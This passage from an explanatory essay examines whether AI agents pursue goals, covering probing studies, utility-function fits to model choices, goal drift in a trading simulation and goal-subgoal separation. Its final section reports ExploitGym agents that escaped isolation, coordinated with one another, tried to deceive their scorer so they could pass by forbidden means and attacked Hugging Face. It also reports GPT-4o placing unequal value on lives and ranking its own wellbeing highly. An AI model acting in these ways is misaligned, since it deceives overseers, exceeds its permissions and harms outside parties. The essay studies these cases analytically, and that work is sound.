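Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the now useless key. The agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong steps were towards it. In another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent in the same grid without a key. With about a hundred runs of each, that difference could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate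 keys with progress in games.

This resembles the delivery robot that keeps collecting keys when it has nothing to deliver, but it is weaker evidence of a new final goal because distraction would explain the results equally well. The agent usually left the key alone when fetching it required a detour, and nobody tested whether it would find another route to a key when something blocked the first.

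To find out how the agent represented the grid, the researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict what was in each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. Even in the largest grids, it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it was worse at finding walls. The agent therefore seemed to have a rough map that included the goal but lacked many of the walls.

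On average, 58 per cent of the agent's wrong steps in the real grid would have been right if the map the probe decoded from its internal activity had been accurate. Someone who watched only the agent's behaviour would count these steps as failures to pursue the goal, but the agent may have been pursuing it with a poor map. The figure probably overstates how often this happened, because there are only four possible steps and more than one is often correct, so some wrong steps would fit a different map by luck. Overall, the agent's steps also fitted the map less well than the real grid, with about 87 per cent right in the real grid and 82.5 per cent right on the map.

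After the model had reasoned, the probes' accuracy in reading the map fell from about 75 to 60 per cent, while their accuracy in predicting the agent's next step rose from 42 to 66 per cent. The probes could seldom recover a whole plan. Even the best predicted the next five steps correctly in only 7 per cent of runs, though guessing would succeed in 0.1 per cent.

A probe can also find information that the model does not use. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to change where it represented the goal or the agent. The model's choice of steps changed only when they altered every layer at once. Altering a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. It is therefore unclear whether the agent uses that map to choose its steps.

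### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any of these methods measures an objective property of an agent. In their view, a score describes how well an observer's model fits the agent, and an observer with a different model could get a different score without being wrong.

One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and it may want it now or be happy to wait. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a large margin. In each case, the different goals can predict the same behaviour, and adding conditions produces more of them.

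They also object that MacDermott and colleagues' method assumes a single agent whose surroundings do not respond to it. Suppose one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese. The second mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the first has to work out which before deciding what to do. An observer must then model each mouse's model of the other, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. Most real AI agents deal with people or other agents, so this assumption seriously limits the method.

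Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the agent does not solve the problem, because two systems can pursue the same goal by quite different internal means. The goal may also depend partly on the agent's surroundings. A mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow is directed towards cheese only because the yellow things around it are cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 very small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the classifier did no better than chance.

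That experiment is only weak evidence against the work on GPT-OSS-20B, because Arghal and colleagues' probes read the model's activity during the task, not its raw weights. The probes showed where the model located the goal square, but this doesn't show that the model was aiming to reach it, because a model that only had to describe the grid might have represented the square in the same way.

Rajcic and Søgaard are open to one reply to their argument, which is that someone can accept that goal-directedness is elusive in theory and still use the measures as practical tools, if they are clear about what the measures assume. MacDermott and colleagues already say something similar. They regard a score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a low score may mean only that the observer chose the wrong variables.

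An observer chooses which goals to compare, but the agent's behaviour determines which of them predicts it best. To find out whether the mouse wants cheese or anything yellow, an observer can put a yellow sponge in the grid and see where the mouse goes. MacDermott and colleagues suggest using changes of this kind to separate true goals from ones that happen to fit the behaviour. No series of tests will rule out every possible refinement of a goal, but the same is true of people, and we can still find out whether someone wants to win at tennis.

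Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to monitor AI systems by observing them in realistic simulations and recording features such as persistence, without attributing goals to them. This would avoid some of the difficulties of defining goals. However, an engineer who sees an agent persist in a simulation needs some hypothesis about what it was persisting at to predict what it would do elsewhere.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

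In the block and grid experiments, the researchers chose the goal. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked instead for preferences that nobody had assigned. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models available by early 2025, including GPT-4o, which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always chose "A" would be counted as indifferent between them.

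Models do not always give the same answer twice, so the researchers gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and assumed that the utility varies around its average from one question to the next. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a difference of 0 gives a probability of one half. If x has an average utility of 2, y has an average of 1 and each has σ² = 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or 84 per cent. The researchers chose the values of μ and σ that best fitted some of the answers and used those values to predict other answers.

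The predictions were more accurate for more capable models, with capability measured by Mazeika and colleagues using a test of general knowledge. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes. They also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. They valued some situations roughly in proportion to how likely those situations were to lead to a good result, as a planner values steps towards a goal. Asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

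Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed, much as the fixed-utility view predicts. Mazeika and colleagues add that this result does not show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

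The formula can fit a model's choices well even if the model cannot compare some of the options. For example, the owner of the Fabergé egg has a preferential gap between her wedding album and the egg, with or without the dollar. Suppose the formula gives the egg an average utility of 5 and the egg with a dollar 5.1, both with a tiny spread, and gives the album an average of 5.05 with a spread of 5. It then predicts that she will nearly always choose the egg with the dollar over the egg alone, and will choose the album about half the time against either. If she chooses at random when she has no preference, the fit will be excellent, and her preferential gap will look like noise in how she values the album.

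### Asking in a different way

Mazeika and colleagues report that a model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly, even though its choices imply that it does. They take the choices to reveal its real values. But the model also reliably gives this denial, and a critic can ask why an answer of "A" or "B" should be better evidence of its values.

Other researchers, using different formats, have found much less order. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested seven systems, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, on several kinds of trade-off. Of 48 combinations of a model and a kind of trade-off, only 5 showed meaningfully coherent preferences, and 26 showed no detectable structure. Claude Opus 4.1 was extremely sensitive to deletion and did not respond to anything else, which looks more like one specialised reaction than a general ranking of outcomes.

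*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares models' stated principles with the principles their choices follow in specific situations. It excludes Claude because Claude's answers to the general questions were so neutral that they showed no consistent stated preference to compare. A survey that accepts only "A" or "B" cannot record such neutrality.

A related problem affects models that judge what somebody else would prefer. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a model that has read a description of a person judges as if each item had a fixed dollar value to that person. For example, if a mug is worth $8 more to the person than a pen, a mug at $10 and a pen at $2 should be equally good offers. The models' judgements were not consistent in this way. This is evidence about how models use numbers in general, and only indirectly about any preferences of their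 own.

These results do not directly contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues, because the questions and most of the models differed. A cleaner test would be to give the same models the same pairs of outcomes in several formats, fit a separate utility function to the answers from each format, and check whether the functions match.

### Do preferred outcomes make a model work harder?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the survey on newer models and then tested whether the preferences had any effect outside it. They used DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The outcomes were policies and numbers of lives saved, grouped by nationality, religion or animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of new choices, so the orderly preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found in older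 models also appear in newer ones.

Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese. The instructions presented the task as a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the instructions used an outcome the model had ranked highly, and the other used one it had ranked low. A panel of three other models compared the two entries without knowing which version each came from.

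| What differed between the two entries | How often the first won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome as the prize, against a less preferred one | 51% |
| An appeal to try hard, against no appeal | 77% |
| "World-class" in the description of the writer, against "skilled" | 61% |
| A harmful outcome as the prize, against no prize | 41% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The other three rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the panel could tell the difference. In the last case, the models apparently did worse work for a cause they objected to.

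If effort didn't reduce its utility, a maximiser would do its best for any good outcome, and the size of the prize wouldn't matter. But the models' work improved when they were urged to try hard, so they had been holding back, which a maximiser does only if effort reduces its utility. Suppose that trying harder raises the chance of winning by 0.1 and uses up 1 unit of utility. It is worthwhile for a prize worth 20 units, which adds 2 on average, but not for a prize worth 5, which adds only 0.5. Across thousands of comparisons, some prizes should have been large enough to justify the extra effort and others too small.

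A better reply for the defender is that a model may not believe that the sponsor exists, or that its essay could affect anyone's life. The models' response to harmful prizes counts against this, though not decisively. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and a model could react this way without any belief about consequences. The defender could also reply that preferences may affect what a model chooses to do but not how well it does it. Slama and colleagues (2026), whom Zhou and Ackerman cite, found that models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their performance.

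### What a good fit shows

When a utility function fits a model's answers well, a single ranking summarises those answers and can be used to predict new answers to the same kind of question. This is a discovery, because a system trained to continue text could have made cyclic choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. But a good fit doesn't show that the model computes its answers from a utility function. The vacuum cleaner with three rules also behaves as if it maximised utility, and a model that answered every question by predicting what a thoughtful assistant would say could also produce a consistent ranking.

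Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to read an outcome's fitted utility from a model's internal activity. In larger models, these probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. When they retrained a model to share the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens, its answers changed in new scenarios as well. These results suggest that the answers have a common source in the model. But the experiments on GPT-OSS-20B show that a probe can read information from a place where changing that information has no effect. To show that a model uses its utilities, researchers would have to change the internal value of one outcome and check that all choices involving that outcome change while the others stay the same.

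Even if a utility function did produce the model's survey answers, it might not govern what the model does as an agent. The survey asks a model to rank states of the world, which it can do without adopting any of them as a goal. A fitted function would be a good model of an agent if it predicted which tasks the agent took on, how much effort it made and when it stopped. So far, instructions have been a better predictor. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, whether a model had been told to try hard strongly predicted which of two essays was better, while its preference among the prizes predicted almost nothing.

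## Whether choosing goals can be kept apart from carrying them out

If instructions are a better predictor of what language-model agents do than any preferences of their own, people might choose the goals and leave only the execution to machines, but carrying out one goal can require choosing another. When the post room told the delivery robot where to take a parcel, the robot had to decide to fetch a key first, which nobody had mentioned. If the robot made no such decisions about what to aim for, it would matter much less whether it pursues goals or maximises utility.

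### Plans without goals, and goals without plans

The essay *Decomposing Agency* divides an agent into four parts: goals, the ability to act, awareness of the situation, and the ability to plan. Someone making tea wants a cup of tea, has hands and legs, knows where the kettle is, and works out that she should go downstairs and switch it on. She supplies all four herself, but different people can also supply them. A patient may follow her doctor's treatment plan at home. A company has the legal goal of making money for its shareholders but cannot plan, so its board plans for it.

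A planner with no goals of its own is a function with two inputs:

plan(s, g) = a

Here s is a description of the situation, g is a goal, and a is an action that serves g at least to some degree. Google Maps finds such actions for journeys, and it works the same way whether the user enters Leeds or York as the destination. In the discussion of *FAQ*, a post about AI systems that are neutral between goals, a commenter suggests a more general planner that would search through possible actions and score them by a rule the user supplies. People can plan this way too, as when a homeowner works out how a burglar would get into her house.

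*Decomposing Agency* credits Eric Drexler's work as a major inspiration. Drexler has argued that advanced AI could consist of many separate services instead of one agent with its own goals. Each service would use limited time and resources to do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and then hand over the result.

Under this arrangement, the post room would ask one service for a plan, read it, and send the robot to the front desk for the key. The robot would fetch the key, report back and stop. It would have no reason to go on collecting keys next month, or to stop a technician from changing its program, because none of its goals would outlast the errand. The time limit matters as much as the narrow task. The agent that kept recounting its hundred parts also had a narrow task, but a ten-minute deadline would have forced it to stop. Engineers could also test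 the planner separately, by giving it many goals and checking whether its plans ever served some other purpose.

*Decomposing Agency* concedes that it may be hard to build a strong general planner without accidentally making it pursue something. Developers could also deliberately give a planner ulterior motives. Some of these biases would be fairly harmless, such as never suggesting anything illegal, because a limit on the form of a plan is unlikely to make the planner seek power. The essay establishes that choosing goals can be separated from carrying them out in principle, and its examples show that the two are sometimes separate in practice. It leaves open how well a separated system would perform, and one of its authors later wrote that it asked far more questions than it answered.

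### Keeping wishes out of forecasts

*Separating Prediction from Goal-Seeking*, a post from March 2026, defends a related separation within a single mind. It argues that people forecast badly when they let their wants affect which futures they are willing to imagine. Someone who can't bear to think about her business failing will not prepare for it, even if the failure is easy to foresee. The post recommends imagining all the possibilities first, however unwelcome, and using one's preferences only to decide what to do now.

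Wishful forecasting can lead the robot to choose a worse option. In the earlier example, the front desk has the right key with probability 0.8, so going there is worth 6.6 after accounting for the trip. Suppose another way in is worth 7. If wanting the key to be at the desk leads the robot to assume that it is there, the robot will value the trip at 8 and go to the desk, which is worth 0.4 less on average than the other way in.

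The post is, by its own account, based mostly on informal observation of people. Its advice to leave later decisions to one's later self also fits poorly with Bratman's view that plans help because they settle some decisions in advance. The post separates wanting from forecasting, whereas the post room is meant to separate choosing a goal from pursuing it. These separations differ because someone who forecasts without bias may still choose all her own goals.

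A machine that only made forecasts could be a useful part of a system that separates choosing goals from carrying them out. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* observes that predictors do not seem to look for ways to achieve goals of their own. But they can produce goal-directed behaviour, because an accurate prediction of a goal-seeking agent's next action is itself a goal-directed step. If such a predictor controls a robot's wheels, the robot will pursue the goals of whatever agent the predictor is imitating.

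### Subgoals at every level

The strongest reason to doubt that people can keep the choice of goals to themselves is that any long task requires new goals. In the belief-desire-intention loop, the robot repeatedly goes back from carrying out one goal to generating another. If every goal leads to three subgoals, and this happens four times over, the post room's one instruction produces 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 further goals. If a person approves only the first three, the robot chooses the other 117. If she approves all 120, she saves little or no work by having the robot deliver the parcel.

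A person could instead approve goals by their consequences, whatever their level. The robot might have to ask before it leaves the building, spends money or does anything it cannot undo. This seems more practical, but the robot must then recognise which of its subgoals fall under the rule, even while it pursues a goal that the rule may obstruct.

*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) treats forming objectives and planning as separate abilities. It reports that current agents can break a task into steps but still depend on outside instructions. This fairly describes most deployed agents, whose first goal comes from a user. It is less true of Cloos and colleagues' agents on the simulated island, which set their own tasks.

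*Managed vs Unmanaged Agency*, a post from February 2026, discusses how a system can keep control of the subgoals it creates. In its example, an agent wants caffeine, decides on coffee and starts a subprocess to get some. The coffee machine is broken, so the agent decides to have tea instead. The coffee subprocess should now stop. If it pursued coffee as a goal in its own right, it would keep trying to send the agent to a coffee shop, and might sabotage the agent's attempt to get tea.

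The post describes two ways to prevent this. The agent can manage the subprocess, for example by limiting what it can do, making it report its reasoning and keeping the power to shut it down. Or the agent can select a subprocess that it trusts because that subprocess already values honesty and cooperation. However, management that blocks a few harmful actions may also block many useful ones. An assistant who needs permission to contact any supplier will not place improper orders, but will be slow to replace a broken part. The post therefore suggests that closely managed AI systems may lose out to freer ones.

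Several readers doubted that human minds work this way. One, who had worked in computational neuroscience, argued that people can plan for only one goal at a time, so a person's goals take turns using the same planning ability instead of each having its own agent. Another replied that when he delays going to bed, some of his drives seem to work against others at the same time. The dispute matters less for software, because an AI agent can start other agents that run simultaneously. Whether such a subprocess stops when its purpose is gone is a practical question about its design.

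### What states a goal and what makes it effective

A system that keeps goals separate needs somewhere to store them. In *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect*, the alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt, 2023) asks what else an agent must contain before a stated goal can determine what the agent does. He coined the three terms in the title to name the three parts of his answer.

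The first part states the goal, which for the delivery robot is the destination stored in its memory. The second part turns that statement into effects in the world, and includes the robot's map, its planner and the connection between them. Without this part, Benson-Tilsen writes, the goal is "just an inscription on a box". The third part is whatever built the other two, here the engineers who wrote the program and any learning that has since changed it.

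He defines the second part as the smallest set of things that makes the goal effective, so that someone can understand it without understanding the whole agent. To predict that the robot will reach the third floor, an observer only needs to know that its map is accurate and that the planner uses it properly. She doesn't need to know every corridor on the map. The set can also include things outside the robot. If a person can change the robot in any way she likes, as the person in the post room can in the divided system, its goal stays in force only because she has left it there, so an explanation of where the parcels end up has to include her.

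Benson-Tilsen suspected that most minds have the second part without a clear version of the first. His example was a woman with a drive to protect her children before she has any. When a child is born, the drive becomes the goal of protecting that child. He later called this description strange, because the earlier drive already includes a preference about which goals to form, and that preference helps define what she wants.

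When a reader asked about values such as democracy and justice, he went further and accepted that his first two parts blur together. A person can value a way of thinking or deciding as well as an outcome, and her way of thinking also turns her goals into effects. Suppose the post room tells the robot never to report a delivery it has not made. This goal has to govern the robot's memory, planning and messages, and no destination on the map represents it. An engineer who replaced the planner might remove the goal by accident.

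Choosing goals is therefore easiest to separate from carrying them out when the goals name an outcome, such as a parcel on a desk, and hardest when they concern how to act. People would most want an executor to respect goals about how to act while it chooses its 117 subgoals.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Developers usually write a language-model agent's goal in a separate place, the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before anything else. The agent can gradually depart from its assigned goal, a problem called goal drift, even when the prompt doesn't change.

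Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having models manage the investments of an imaginary firm. In one version, they instructed the agent to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and in another to maximise profit. At each step, which represented a quarter of a year, the agent read the latest prices and bought or sold shares. They tested four models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) and ran each condition with 20 random seeds.

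In the first experiment, news stories and emails pressed the agent towards the other goal for 30 steps, without ever instructing it to change. The drift score compares the agent's investments with those of the same model under no pressure:

GD = max(0, φ_b − φ_e)

Here φ_b is the share of its budget that the agent puts into suitable companies when it is not under pressure, and φ_e is the share when it is. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2.

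When the prompt only stated the goal, every model drifted. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal. A prompt that told the agent to pursue its goal and ignore the other greatly reduced drift in every case. While designing the experiment, the researchers also found that an email had more effect if it explained how the agent could help pension funds than if it bluntly demanded a change. The models may therefore have been acting on a general disposition to be helpful, which they acquired in training and which the prompt did not mention.

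The second experiment is closer to a means becoming an end. Arike and colleagues still gave the agent the final goal of low emissions, but told it to make profits first, until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to detect that the fund was large enough, sell the polluting companies and buy cleaner ones. They varied how long the profit phase lasted and observed the agent for ten steps afterwards.

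All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, though by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even when the profit phase lasted 64 steps and filled more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). At worst, it was slightly slow to sell. The models generally stopped buying shares in polluting companies more readily than they sold the ones they already owned.

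In at least one version of the experiment, GPT-4o mini seems to have drifted because it was imitating its own earlier replies. In that version, the researchers replaced everything the agent had written and done in the first phase with random strings of characters, which express no desire for profit. Drift still increased with the number of these examples. Replacing the whole phase with one word fragment, repeated to the same length, caused much less drift, which suggests that distance from the prompt was not the main cause. When the researchers also applied pressure towards profit and asked the agent at the end what its goal was, it usually gave one closer to profit than to low emissions, which could suggest that it had come to want profit for its own sake.

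Swapping the models' records had a similar effect. GPT-4o mini drifted less when given Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought some of the wrong shares when given GPT-4o mini's. Arike and colleagues regard the evidence for imitation as only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. They also advise against using the test to compare newer models, since it was already too easy for the best of the four. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) argues that pressure from an agent's context can still undermine its goals.

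These experiments count against the simplest way of separating the choice of goals from their execution. The stated goal stayed in place, unaltered, but the agent's record of carrying it out changed what the agent pursued. A designer could reduce the problem by starting a fresh agent for each stage and giving it the goal again, which is roughly what Drexler's services would do.

### The agents that wanted to understand their scorer

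In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of computer security skills. Each task asked the agent to obtain a hidden piece of data from a program by exploiting one particular flaw, and the instructions made clear that other methods would not count. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be exploited in the permitted way. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

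Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly because they wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected to find the agents stealing answers, but they already knew how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them, so they looked for information that would help them deceive it.

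Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 as having a broader interest in gaining shared resources, 44 as exploring opportunistically and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60. The researchers did not have time to check this sorting closely, and they warn that the model made mistakes elsewhere in the investigation.

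Nobody had assigned the agents the goal of understanding the scorer, but it was still an instrumental goal rather than a final one. They wanted to understand the scorer in order to deceive it, and to deceive it in order to pass. One agent that directed much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's systems would be connected to its task. When the agents it had sent to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as one would expect if the attack was only a means.

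The more important change was in the agents' higher-level goal. OpenAI had asked them to complete the tasks in the permitted way, and an agent with that goal would have stopped once it was sure its task was impossible. These agents kept looking for a way to pass without doing the task, so passing was not a means of doing it. A defender of the fixed-goal view could reply, as Miller and colleagues do about wireheading, that passing had been the agents' goal all along. An agent that knows it will be scored might also interpret its instructions as a request to pass.

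The agents' help for each other is harder to explain as a way of passing. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt but would give the others useful information. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." By that reasoning, the agent had nothing to lose by volunteering, but it had nothing to gain either, so the reasoning doesn't explain why it volunteered. Other agents passed on discoveries as their own runs were ending, or worked on problems unrelated to their tasks. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents may also have taken requests from other agents as instructions.

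The incident also shows that a system can separate choosing goals from executing them without leaving the choice to people. At its most active, the leading agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work from it, directly or through others. The agents also had rules for managing each other that let an agent ask for objections before doing something risky. These sometimes worked, as when an agent dropped a plan because another objected on ethical grounds. But in another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, received none and went ahead.

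### Subgoal, habit or final goal?

An agent could look for information about its scorer as a subgoal of passing, out of a habit from training, or as a new final goal. Telling these explanations apart requires situations in which they predict different behaviour. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* illustrates the problem with two game-playing programs. Even if they play identically, the one that searches for winning moves seems to be trying to win, while the one that reads its moves from a table does not.

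The persistence test, which removes the original reason for a goal and observes whether the agent keeps it, gives one such situation. Others come from moving the agent to a new setting or getting in its way:

| Change | If it is a subgoal of passing | If it is a habit | If it is a final goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sees that it has already passed | It loses interest | It may carry on for a while | It keeps investigating |
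| Investigating would make it fail | It stops | It may investigate anyway | It investigates if it wants the knowledge more than the pass |
| It has a new kind of task, and passing doesn't depend on the scorer's workings | It ignores the scorer | It investigates if the task resembles its training | It investigates when it gets the chance |
| Something blocks its usual way of investigating | It finds another way if that would help it pass | It probably gives up | It finds another way |

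No single row is enough. For example, an agent that investigates after passing may not believe the result is final, and the agents in July held at least one false belief about how their scorer worked. The incident did not include the first test, because many of the agents, including the leading ones, stopped running at the same moment, probably before submitting anything, so nobody could see whether they would have stayed interested after passing.

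Researchers would also have to repeat the tests in fresh runs. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* distinguishes an agent that seeks means to an end during one run from a model that does so in general. An agent that had read hundreds of messages about the scorer might pursue the subject to the end of its run, while a new copy of the same model did not. The goal would then be specific to that run and its record, much as the drift in the trading simulation seemed to be. If new copies pursued the subject without having read any messages, the cause would have to be in the model.

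Training records could help explain how the model became interested in its scorers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether they can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. They could train a copy of the model without the suspected runs and see whether it still studied its scorers. This would show where the interest came from, but not whether it was a habit or a final goal, because training can produce either. Kate's love of surgery also has a history, but she still pursues surgery for its own sake.

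The evidence from July best fits the agents pursuing the scorer as a subgoal, since they gave reasons that led back to passing and at least one lost interest when the search stopped looking useful. The evidence does not settle why they wanted to pass by forbidden means, or why they helped each other. To investigate why they helped, researchers could let an agent pass its task and then show it that another agent was stuck, without asking it to help. If it gave up some of its remaining time to help, neither its own score nor an instruction could explain why. If it also did so in settings unlike its training, and found another way to help when the first one failed, helping other agents would look like one of its final goals.
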